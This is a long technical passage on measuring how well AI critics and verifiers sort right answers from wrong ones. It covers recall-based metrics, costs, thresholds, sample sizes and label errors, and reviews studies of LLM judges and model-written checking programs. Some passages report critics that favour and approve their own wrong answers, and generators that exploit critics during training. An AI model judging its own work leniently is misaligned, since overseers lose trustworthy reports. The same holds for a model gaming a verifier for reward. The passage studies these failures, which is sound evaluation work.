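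Chicco and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue for MCC. In one of their examples, one case in a thousand is positive, and a classifier flags 99% of the positives and accepts 95% of the negatives. It finds 100 of the 101 positives but raises 5,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its flags are right. Its J is 0.94 and its MCC is 0.14. They point out that a high MCC guarantees that both recalls are high, most flags are right and most acceptances are right, while a high balanced accuracy guarantees the two recalls and only one of the other two. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) makes a similar case against accuracy and F1.

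But a critic with a low MCC can still be useful. Chicco and colleagues note that in their example, a positive result raises the probability of a true positive 19-fold, and a negative result is almost certainly right. A critic like this could clear about 95% of the answers and leave the rest for a closer check. The recalls and the flag precision together show this, but the MCC of 0.14 does not.

### What each mistake costs

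Plain accuracy weights missed errors and false alarms equally, while balanced accuracy gives more weight to mistakes on the rarer class. One missed error among 100 wrong answers lowers error recall by a full percentage point, but one false alarm among 900 correct answers lowers acceptance recall by only a ninth of a point. At an error share of 10%, balanced accuracy therefore treats a missed error as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio rises to 19 to 1 at an error share of 5% and 99 to 1 at 1%. Ferrer shows that, in general, balanced accuracy weights each mistake by the inverse of how common its class is.

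Neither ratio has anything to do with the harm a mistake does. Ferrer's alternative is to state the costs openly and add them up. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed error costs c units, then in the running example:

- the lenient critic costs 80c + 18
- the strict critic costs 20c + 135
- approving everything costs 100c
- flagging everything costs 900

The strict critic does less total harm than the lenient one when 60c exceeds 117, that is, when a missed error does more than 1.95 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes five minutes of a reviewer's time, the strict critic is the better choice when a missed error does more than about ten minutes' worth of harm.

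| Cost of a missed error (false alarm = 1) | Lenient | Strict | Approve everything | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 155 | 100 | 900 |
| 2 | 178 | 175 | 200 | 900 |
| 5 | 418 | 235 | 500 | 900 |
| 9 | 738 | 315 | 900 | 900 |
| 50 | 4,018 | 1,135 | 5,000 | 900 |

In the last row, missed errors weigh so heavily that the lowest-cost policy is to ignore all the critics and recheck every answer. Ferrer recommends dividing a system's cost by that of the better blanket policy. A result above 1 means we would do better without the system. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the result is 0.82 for the lenient critic and 0.35 for the strict one. Both equal exactly 1 − J.

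The break-even ratio rises as errors become rarer:

break-even ratio = [(1 − error share) / error share] × (gap in acceptance recall / gap in error recall)

For the lenient and strict critics, the second part is 13/60. At an error share of 5%, the strict critic is the better choice only if a missed error is more than 4.1 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 1% the threshold rises to 21 times.

The same calculation applies to the first example from Collot and colleagues, where critic A catches 16 more violations than critic B but raises 64 more false alarms. A is the better choice for a reviewer only if a missed violation is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. That is surely true of a serious safety violation, but it may well not be true of a formatting mistake, in which case B, which has the higher accuracy and F1, would be the better choice.

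### Thresholds and the ROC curve

If a critic gives a probability that the answer is wrong, its two recalls depend on the threshold the evaluator sets for flagging an answer. Lowering the threshold flags more answers, which raises error recall and lowers acceptance recall. The lenient and strict critics could be the same model at two thresholds. In that case, the difference between a balanced accuracy of 59% and one of 82.5% would come entirely from a setting that anyone can change after the critic has run.

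A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the settings, with one point for each threshold. The horizontal axis is the share of correct answers the critic flags, and the vertical axis is error recall. The lenient setting lies at (2%, 20%) and the strict one at (15%, 80%). Random flagging gives points on the diagonal, and J is a point's height above it.

With stated costs, we can calculate the best threshold instead of searching for it. Accepting an answer that has probability p of being wrong costs p × c on average, and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

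p > 1 / (1 + c)

The threshold is one third if a missed error is twice as bad as a false alarm, and one half if the two are equally bad. Ferrer derives this rule from decision theory and stresses that it works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If they are not, the evaluator has to set the threshold using labelled answers and leave those answers out of the final score.

Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold with the highest J instead. For a calibrated critic, that threshold equals the error share, which is equivalent to setting c at (1 − error share) / error share. When 10% of answers are wrong, the rule flags even an answer that is 88% likely to be right. That may suit a study comparing generators, but few reviewers would want such answers in their queue.

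The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes the whole curve in one number. As *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* explains, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Here, that is the probability that the critic gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Like balanced accuracy, AUROC does not change with the error share, provided the recalls at each threshold stay the same. We can't calculate AUROC properly from the counts in the running example because it requires a score for every answer. If the two settings belong to one critic, joining their points to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of 0.83. With only a yes-or-no verdict per answer, the same construction gives the balanced accuracy.

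AUROC is useful for judging how well a critic could perform with a well-chosen threshold. Collot and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between AUROC and J in their data, compared with 0.56 between F1 and J. But AUROC leaves out several things that matter once the critic is in use.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If we divide all of a critic's probabilities by ten, AUROC stays the same, but a user who flags answers above 50% will now approve everything. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. One critic might spot half of the wrong answers without any false alarms but be unable to tell the rest from correct answers. Another might give its lowest suspicion scores to half of the correct answers but be unable to tell the rest from wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.75 and, at their best thresholds, a balanced accuracy of 75%. The first suits a reviewer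 with little time, because every flag is right. The second is better when every error must be caught, because half of the correct answers can safely skip review.

In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) propose MCC as the standard. That would score the verdicts people receive, but the score would again depend on the error share.

Another option is to fix recall on one class and compare critics on the other, for instance by measuring error recall when at most 5% of correct answers are flagged. This suits tasks with a hard limit, such as a fixed number of review hours. Ferrer warns that evaluators often pick the threshold on the same data they report, so every critic meets the limit exactly. In use, the threshold has to be set in advance, and the fixed recall will end up above or below its target on new answers.

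### What to report

A report should give the two recalls first, along with their sampling error and the threshold that produced them. None of the other scores can replace the recalls, and anyone who knows the error share can calculate the other verdict scores from them.

The next score is flag precision, calculated for the share of errors expected in use. Test sets often contain a much higher share of errors than real traffic does. The strict critic's flag precision is 84% on a test set where half the answers are wrong, but it would be 22% in use where 5% are wrong, if the critic's recalls stayed the same.

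A single summary score can help rank critics, and the choice of score depends on what the critic is for. Balanced accuracy is a good default for comparing generators, with MCC at a realistic error share as a check when two critics are close. Expected cost is better when people or programs act on each verdict, even if the cost ratio is only a rough guess, because readers can substitute their own ratio. AUROC suits critics whose threshold hasn't been set. It is also closer than the other scores to what matters in best-of-N sampling, where the critic only has to rank the answers. For that use, it should be computed separately for each question, since the critic never has to compare answers to different questions.

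## Do critics in practice approve too much or reject too much?

Critics do both, depending largely on how they work. Language models that read an answer and write a verdict usually approve too much. Fixed rules, and checking programs that a model writes before it has seen any answer, usually reject too much.

A critic leans towards approval if its acceptance recall is higher than its error recall, and towards rejection if its acceptance recall is lower. Comparing the number of false alarms with the number of missed errors can mislead, because both numbers also depend on the error share. The strict critic in the running example makes far more false alarms than missed errors, yet its two recalls are almost equal.

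### Written verdicts

Jin and colleagues had six small open-weight models judge their own answers to medical-image questions from five datasets. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers and about 81% of their correct ones, a figure derived from the published balanced accuracies. Given these rates and the fact that 48.5% of the verdicts were wrong, roughly 57% of the answers must have been wrong. Flagging every answer as wrong would therefore have been right about 57% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the models' verdicts.

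Acceptance recall was higher than error recall in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, but the gap varied. Phi-4-Multimodal accepted 64% of its correct answers and 46% of its wrong ones. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted 97% of its correct answers and 92% of its wrong ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that an answer was correct.

Jin and colleagues also estimate that the odds of a wrong verdict were about 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was correct. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and they climb steeply as the probability nears 100%. The average error rates give odds of 2.45 for wrong answers and 0.23 for correct ones, a ratio of about 11. In terms of probability, a wrong verdict was just under four times as likely for a wrong answer as for a correct one. The figure of 56 is an adjusted estimate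 from individual verdicts, and it combines critics whose ratios, calculated from each model's average rates, range from 1.5 for Phi-4-Multimodal to about 400 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The ratio measures only how strongly a critic leans towards accepting answers, not how well it distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. A critic that accepts a random 95% of all answers has a ratio of 361.

Judging an answer is easier with a reference to compare it with, but Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that language models given a reference also tend to accept too much. Some of the figures behind this conclusion are ambiguous. For example, the critic that wrongly accepted 168 of 500 answers and wrongly rejected 81 leans towards approval only if fewer than about two thirds of the answers were wrong. The survey also cites Mahmoud and colleagues, who tested a weak critic that checks answers against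 a list of criteria. Measured against a panel of stronger models, it had 10.3% false acceptances and 6.8% false rejections on medical criteria, and 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones.

The AceMath reward model is an exception and is strongly biased towards rejection. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot than a generator's natural mistakes.

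Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to measure directly whether critics lean towards approving or rejecting answers. Their critics judged nine models' short answers to trivia questions and could see the reference answers. The analysis assumes that a critic knows the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guesses, and it estimates how often the critic guesses "correct" rather than "incorrect". Seven of the eight critics with published estimates guessed "correct" more than half the time, from 69% for GPT-4 Turbo to 99% for Llama-2 70B.

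Under this assumption, the probability of knowing the verdict equals Youden's J, as in the previous section's exam example, so we can calculate the recalls. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates imply an acceptance recall of 96% and an error recall of 91%, while Llama-2 70B's imply nearly 100% and 66%. The best critics raised false alarms more often than they missed errors, but this is consistent with a slight lean towards approval. With GPT-4 Turbo's recalls, it would happen whenever fewer than 31% of the answers were wrong.

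Detection also depended on the kind of error. In a sample of answers from one generator, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the incomplete ones, such as "Edward" where the question called for "Edward VI".

### Fixed rules and generated programs

Rule-based checkers compare a final answer with the answer key by matching text or applying mathematical rules. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checkers accept are correct. But on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

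Whether programs that test code approve too much or reject too much seems to depend on who writes the tests. Standard test suites often pass faulty code because they check too little. When language models wrote tests to fill these gaps, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

Yin and colleagues studied model-written checks on a larger scale in *VerifierBench*. A model receives the instruction and environment of an agent task, such as changing an order in a simulated shop or fixing a bug in a code repository, and writes a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any proposed solution. The researchers then run the program on a hidden set of solutions. A critic that reads a solution before giving its verdict can respond to what it finds, but a model writing a program has to foresee every valid solution, and one wrong assumption can spoil all the verdicts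 on a task.

The researchers wrote the test solutions themselves instead of collecting them from a generator. The set contains reference solutions, valid variants and deliberately faulty versions, so its error share of 68.6% reflects their design. All 19 models wrote programs that were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting valid ones (21.1% to 70.2%). The table shows six of the models.

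| Model | Acceptance recall | Error recall | Normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

The last column, which determines the ranking, is Youden's J in percentage points. Yin and colleagues calculate both recalls for each task and then average over tasks, so a task with many test solutions counts no more than any other. Accepting or rejecting everything scores 0, but a program that never returns a usable verdict scores −100.

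Plain accuracy would have made the strict programs look better than they were, because most of the solutions are invalid. Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini's programs gave the right verdict on 67% of all solutions, while a program that rejected everything would have been right on 68.6%.

Small differences in the ranking mean little, because each model had only one scored program per task and the researchers did not test the differences for significance. The scores also depend on the agent framework, the software that manages a model's prompts and tools. The table uses the same framework for all models. Claude Opus 4.8 rises to 66.2, above GPT-6-astra's score in the table, when it runs in Anthropic's own framework, Claude Code. GPT-5.6-sol falls to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex.

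In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of false alarms (valid solutions rejected) came from programs that rejected every solution they were given. In a separate run, 75 of GPT-6-astra's 222 programs rejected everything. Acceptance recall for the whole run was 64.0% and error recall was 95.0%, and without those 75 tasks they were about 97% and 92%. Three more runs with other settings gave similar results. This model's apparent strictness therefore comes mostly from broken programs, and its other programs lean slightly towards approval. Checking whether each program accepts one known valid solution to its task could identify the broken ones.

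Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty programs to find out what went wrong. One allowed only the tools on a list, but the list omitted a permitted read-only query, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions to a banking task. Another recognised office items by keyword and did not count headphones. The model had tested eight of the programs only on solutions that the faulty check happened to allow. It submitted the other eight without ever seeing a valid solution pass. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each fault is.

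The next table compares the measurements. In *VerifierBench*, tool-call tasks check which functions an agent called, state tasks check what it did or how it left its environment, and code tasks check changes to software. The recalls in the *VerifierBench* rows are averages over the 19 models.

| Measurement | Who wrote the answers | Error share | Acceptance recall | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
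| Jin and colleagues, medical images | The critic itself | About 57% | 81% | 29% |
| Thakur and colleagues, trivia, GPT-4 Turbo | Nine models | Varies by model | 96% (implied) | 91% (implied) |
| Gupta and Joshi, mathematics, AceMath | Wrong answers artificially corrupted | Not given | 61% | 98% |
| Yin and colleagues, tool-call tasks | The researchers | 75% | 79% | 86% |
| Yin and colleagues, state tasks | The researchers | 55% | 28% | 85% |
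| Yin and colleagues, code tasks | The researchers | 70% | 40% | 91% |

### What explains the lean?

Controlled experiments support two explanations for why critics approve too much. Critics are lenient toward their own errors, and they tend to agree with whatever answer they are shown. There is weaker evidence that a critic's bias toward approving or rejecting depends on its ability, the type of task or the wording of the prompt.

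To test whether models judge their own work differently, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from their six models and had every model judge all of them with the authorship hidden. Their analysis adjusted for how lenient each critic was overall and how hard each generator's errors were to spot. For every critic, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

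Critics might simply favour their own answers, right or wrong, so a second experiment used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. On average, critics accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones. They therefore favoured their own work in general and, on average, were especially tolerant of their own mistakes, although for three of the six models this extra tolerance could be zero. Self-judging cannot fully explain critics' leniency, because the critics in the study by Jain and colleagues were lenient even though most of the feedback they judged came from other models.

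The clearest evidence that the proposed answer influences the verdict comes from a test of Phi-4-Multimodal. Jin and colleagues took 255 questions on which the model had accepted an answer and showed it a different answer to each. It accepted the second answer too in 73% of cases. When one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

Seeing the proposed answer does not seem to be the main reason critics approve wrong answers, because hiding it did not help. Each model answered the question again without seeing the first answer, and the first answer was accepted if the two agreed. This method accepted about 90% of the wrong answers, more than the ordinary critics did, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. In a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8% of the second attempts were correct.

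Asking the model a narrower question worked better. In MirageCheck, the model answers the original question again and turns any disagreement with the accepted answer into a specific question about the image. It answers that question in a new session, without seeing either of the two earlier answers. It then decides which of them the observation supports, without knowing which one it had accepted. The acceptance stands only if the observation supports the accepted answer.

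MirageCheck raised average error recall to 60% and lowered acceptance recall to 62%, which almost removed the lean towards acceptance. But balanced accuracy rose only from about 55% to 61%, and the method required roughly nine model calls per answer. Correcting a critic's lean does not by itself make it good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Still, the improvement depended on which acceptances were withdrawn, not just how many. On one dataset, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy by eight points, while withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered it by one.

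The repeated mistakes suggest that critics are lenient partly because they can't solve the problem themselves. A critic that would have given the same wrong answer has little reason to object to it. Jin and colleagues tested part of this idea by asking five models to judge statements, half of them true, about where a marked region lay in 40 medical images. The models gave the right verdict 48% of the time without help, 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when given a correct but irrelevant coordinate. Lacking the relevant fact therefore caused some of the bad verdicts, but the published figures combine wrong approvals with wrong rejections, so they don't show whether it made the critics lenient or strict.

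A critic may also be too strict because it lacks ability. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from Zhou and colleagues in which a critic rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. This is a correlation, and hard problems may differ from easy ones in other ways, such as solution length.

More reasoning does not reliably help either. When Yin and colleagues raised GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort, its normalised score rose 0.5 points in one agent framework and fell 1.3 in another. On tool-call tasks in the first framework, the extra effort led its programs to accept 63 more valid solutions but also 128 more invalid ones, and corrected only three false acceptances.

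The evidence on task type is descriptive. Jin and colleagues found that critics accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on everyday ones, but the two kinds of image came from different datasets. Within medicine, the results for seven types of question overlapped widely. In *VerifierBench*, eight of the 19 models leaned towards approval on tool-call tasks, while all 19 leaned towards rejection on state and code tasks. The task groups also come from different benchmarks and use different environments, so task type may not explain the difference.

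Thakur and colleagues compared four prompts, from a bare request of 45 tokens (words or parts of words) to detailed guidelines with examples at 301 tokens. With detailed instructions, the strongest critics agreed with human judges slightly more and weaker critics agreed less. The comparison measured agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but does not show whether a critic became more lenient or stricter. Anyone who rewrites a prompt to make a critic stricter therefore needs to measure both recalls again.

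## How should the test answers be chosen, and how many errors are needed?

Wrong answers are usually scarce in a test set. If 5% of a generator's answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 errors, and only those 10 can be used to estimate the critic's error recall. For example, in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a checker of individual steps flagged only nine of 587 clinical AI agent runs that a benchmark's own grader had accepted. The study also tested critics on faults that the researchers had deliberately inserted into runs.

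### A natural sample or a balanced one

A natural sample has the same share of errors as real use, so its counts give accuracy and flag precision directly. A balanced set, with as many wrong answers as correct ones, measures recall on each about equally well, but its accuracy and flag precision are what the critic would get if half of all answers in real use were wrong.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests critics of hardware code on a balanced set of 114 pairs of circuit descriptions. Both versions in a pair are written to the same specification, but one is correct and the other fails in simulation. The critic sees only one version and cannot run it. These critics leaned towards rejection, unlike most critics in the previous section that read an answer and write a verdict. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the models wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of the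 correct versions. GPT-5.4's published rates correspond to catching 110 of 114 bugs and accepting 81 of 114 correct versions.

To estimate how a critic would do in use, we give each test answer a weight:

weight of a wrong answer = error share in use / error share in the test set

weight of a correct answer = (1 − error share in use) / (1 − error share in the test set)

If 10% of the code in use were wrong, each buggy version would get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each correct one 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. GPT-5.4's 110 catches would then count as 22 and its 33 false alarms as 59.4, so its flag precision would be 22/81.4, or 27%.

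| GPT-5.4 | Balanced test set | Reweighted to 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error recall | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Acceptance recall | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy | 83.8% | 73.6% |
| Flag precision | 76.9% | 27.0% |

Reweighting corrects the share of wrong answers but not the mix of answers within each class. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 attempts at each problem from every generator and showed the critics eight of them, four correct and four wrong where possible. This design over-represents correct answers to hard problems, which are rare in natural use and which critics tend to reject more often. One reason is that critics often compare an answer with a solution they work out themselves, and that solution can be wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms contained a mistake in its own solution. Acceptance recall measured this way will therefore tend to be lower than in natural use.

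When labelling every answer is too much work, it is safer to label all the flagged answers and a random sample of the accepted ones, then scale the sample up, than to label only the flagged answers. Labelling only those hides every error the critic missed and makes error recall look perfect. The lenient critic flags 38 of 1,000 answers, and 20 of those 38 are wrong. A random tenth of the 962 accepted answers would contain about 8 more errors, which stand for 80. Error recall is then 20/100, or 20%, which is the true figure. Without the scaling, it would come out as 20/28, or 71%.

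### How many errors are enough?

Suppose a critic catches 7 of 10 errors. Its observed error recall is 70%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a range designed to contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, runs from 40% to 89%. With an observed recall p on n errors and z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

In the table, the observed recall stays at 70% while the number of errors varies. The last column shows how many answers someone would have to label to find that many errors in a natural sample.

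| Errors caught | 95% Wilson interval | Answers to label if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40–89% | 200 |
| 14 of 20 | 48–85% | 400 |
| 35 of 50 | 56–81% | 1,000 |
| 70 of 100 | 60–78% | 2,000 |
| 210 of 300 | 65–75% | 6,000 |

The simpler textbook interval, the Wald interval, is p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n). It fails when a critic catches every error, because its width is then zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of Mahmud's 114 bugs, but the Wilson interval still allows a true miss rate of up to about 3%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) considers Wald intervals unrealistic for small test sets and warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. That minimum is low, since a critic that catches 11 of 15 errors could have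 a true recall from 48% to 89%.

Balanced accuracy needs an interval that reflects the uncertainty in both recalls. If the correct and wrong answers are independent samples, its standard error is

½ × √[acceptance recall × (1 − acceptance recall) / correct answers + error recall × (1 − error recall) / wrong answers]

The strict critic's balanced accuracy of 82.5%, measured on 900 correct and 100 wrong answers, has a 95% margin of error of about 4.1 points. Labelling another 900 correct answers would reduce the margin only to 4.0 points, while labelling another 100 wrong answers would reduce it to 3.0. If the original 1,000 answers had been split evenly between correct and wrong, the margin would be 2.3 points. The margin for Youden's J is twice as wide in every case.

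With few errors, it is better to build the interval from the Wilson limits:

lower limit = balanced accuracy − ½ × √[(acceptance recall − its lower limit)² + (error recall − its lower limit)²]

The upper limit uses the upper Wilson limits in the same way. A critic that catches 7 of 10 errors and accepts 171 of 190 correct answers has a balanced accuracy of 80%, with an interval from about 65% to 90%.

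Comparing two critics takes more errors than estimating the recall of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recalls of 70% and 80%, each critic would need about 290 errors if the two judged separate sets. If they judge the same errors, only those they disagree on affect the comparison. About 155 errors are then enough if the better critic alone catches 15% of them and the other alone catches 5%. McNemar's test, which Mahmud used to compare conditions, uses these disagreements.

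All these figures assume that the answers are independent, and several answers to one question usually aren't. Suppose a test set has four wrong answers to each of 25 problems, and the critic's verdicts on the same problem have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 errors then carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert-checked solutions in five domains, handled this by resampling whole groups of related items instead of single items. This method is also a bootstrap, so it needs a reasonable number of groups.

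### Recall depends on who made the errors

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the wrong answers come from a different generator than the one the critic will check. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's mathematical errors and 17% of Qwen3-32B's. If it accepted 95% of correct answers from both, its balanced accuracy would be 81.5% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 56% on Qwen3-32B's. A test set with equal numbers of errors from each would give an error recall of about 42%, far from its recall on either generator alone.

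Anyone who balances a test set is likely to run into this problem, because the easiest way to collect many wrong answers is to ask a weak model. If a team tests the critic on Llama's errors and then uses it on 1,000 answers from Qwen3-32B, 100 of which are wrong, the team will expect the critic to catch 68 errors, but it will catch about 17.

For each problem, Zhou and colleagues picked one wrong answer from each generator at random, and they averaged the results over eight such draws. The trend also held for two critics that reason at length before giving a verdict, for the much larger Qwen3-235B and for different prompts, so it is unlikely to be specific to one critic or prompt.

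*Justified or Just Convincing?* provides similar evidence. It measures how well a model's explanations help a rater judge whether its answers are correct. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger models and additional training greatly improved accuracy, but the explanations did not become more helpful and sometimes became less helpful, particularly for wrong answers.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that a critic's rate of wrong acceptances must be measured on the generator's own errors. A critic may be excellent at catching random mistakes and still accept those its generator tends to make. The paper models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability of acceptance. For some errors this probability is close to 1, so repeating the same check rarely catches them, and averaging them with easier errors hides them.

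Training a generator against a critic could make the mismatch worse, because the generator earns rewards for whatever the critic accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which each answer was only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted such answers 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. Ordinary wrong answers would not have revealed this weakness. A team that uses a critic as a training signal should therefore collect new errors from the generator as training proceeds.

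The best source of test errors is therefore the generator whose answers the critic will judge in use. If that generator rarely fails, sampling many attempts at each problem will produce more errors, but they will have the dependence described above. If a test set mixes generators, error recall should be reported for each one with its own interval, so each generator needs the required number of errors.

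### Wrong labels

Label mistakes distort a critic's scores most when errors are rare. Suppose a test set has 950 correct and 50 wrong answers, and the annotators mislabel 2% of each. They label 19 correct answers as wrong and one wrong answer as correct. A perfect critic flags all 50 answers that are actually wrong, but only 49 of the 68 labelled wrong, so its error recall appears to be 72%. Its acceptance recall still appears to be 99.9%.

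With an error share e and a fraction f of labels flipped in each class, a perfect critic's apparent error recall is

e × (1 − f) / [e × (1 − f) + (1 − e) × f]

If half the answers are really wrong, the same 2% of flipped labels lowers apparent error recall by only 2 points. But this depends on how the balanced set was made. If someone builds it by taking all 68 answers labelled "wrong" from the natural sample and adding 68 labelled "correct", the set includes the 19 mislabelled answers and apparent recall is still 72%. Rechecking those 68 labels would remove nearly all of the distortion, and it is a small job compared with labelling the original 1,000.

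Mahmud's benchmark shows the effect on real data. In six of the original 120 pairs, the "buggy" version did the same thing as the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six pairs produced half of the apparent misses. Before Mahmud removed them, most of the 12 critics seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator. Afterwards, nine critics missed none of that generator's bugs.

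Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, looked for label errors by re-examining false alarms. Their critic checks a proof several times, first as a whole and then in ever smaller parts, and rejects it as soon as any check finds a flaw. They tested it on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded, counting a proof as correct only if it had received full marks. They then read cases in which the critic had rejected a supposedly correct proof. (The paper calls these "false negatives" because it treats correct proofs as positive.)

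| Model used as critic | Cases reviewed | Baseless objection | Minor error | Real critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 reviewed false alarms pointed to a critical error the graders had missed. Whether minor errors should count depends on how strict the standard is. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's false alarms were baseless, so the mislabelled proofs lowered the stronger critics' scores most.

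GPT-5-mini accepted 85% of the proofs labelled correct in the full benchmark. If half of those it rejected were in fact flawed, its acceptance recall would be about 92%. That correction is uncertain, because the estimate of half comes from 10 of 20 reviewed cases, which has a Wilson interval of 30% to 70%. The review also covered only disagreements that could be resolved in the critic's favour. Nobody reread the proofs that both the graders and the critic had accepted, and finding flawed ones among them would lower the critic's error recall. A fair audit would include a random sample of verdicts that agree with the labels.

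Because the human labels were weak, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 label another of their test sets. This is cheap, but scores on that set measure agreement with GPT-5, even where GPT-5 is wrong.

Another response is to keep only items that experts consider clear. Recchia and colleagues tested models on the 222 of 319 items in their medical dataset that they had marked as reliable. This excluded 30% of the items, about the share of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded from *PROCESSBENCH*. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but if the ambiguous cases are the hard ones, measured recall will be higher than recall in actual use.

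### Natural and inserted errors

Inserting errors into good answers solves the problem of scarcity and labels the errors automatically, but the best available comparison suggests that inserted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. For 42 of his circuit designs, Mahmud had both a natural bug, written by a language model that was trying to solve the task, and an artificial one made by a single small change, such as swapping an operator. Together, 12 critics missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 verdicts and the artificial one in 9 of 504, so error recall was 94.4% for natural bugs and 98.2% for artificial ones. The false-alarm rate hardly differed (22% and 21%), as expected, because the correct versions were the same.

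The direction was the same for ten of the 12 critics. Mahmud's significance test gives p < 0.001, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the test pools 12 verdicts on each bug and there are only 42 designs. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is a single visible fault, while a natural bug is in code that a model generated to look right.

The pattern is similar for false citations. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three critics detected 66% to 73% of the false citations that a language model had generated, compared with 92% to 100% of those made with strategies meant to fool a checker. An error designed to deceive evidently isn't always hard to detect.

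*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap in a test where models reviewed code changes and said where the bugs were. The best model's F1 was 0.847 on inserted bugs and 0.066 on real bug fixes from open-source projects. Little of this gap can be attributed to insertion alone, because the real changes were far longer (a median of 117 lines against 5) and the labels marked every line changed by the fix as a bug location, although many fixes also contained reformatting and other unrelated edits. On a separate benchmark of real code changes with human-curated comments, the same model had an F1 of 0.364.

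When test errors are inserted deliberately, the selection also reflects which errors are easy to insert. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested critics of AI-written notes on medical consultations. It paired each flawed note with a clean version and measured how often the critic gave the flawed one the lower score, where 50% is chance. The eight critic designs did so for 79% to 94% of notes with added or altered content, but for only 50% to 63% of notes with omissions. Earlier audits found that omissions make up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. A test set with only added or altered content would be simple to build but would miss the most common type of error.

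Removing a fact was difficult because notes repeat facts. Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed the researchers' checks, compared with 114 of 151 attempts that deliberately left a trace. Fox and colleagues also couldn't use the clinicians' own reference notes as a clean starting point, because all 98 that they audited differed materially from the consultation transcript, with 7 to 11 discrepancies per note on average.

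Errors already present in the source material also distort acceptance recall. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) inserts security flaws into public code and assumes that the original code had none. If a critic finds a flaw that was already there, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. The paper also warns that insertion can leave traces, such as a sudden change of style, that a model might learn to recognize.

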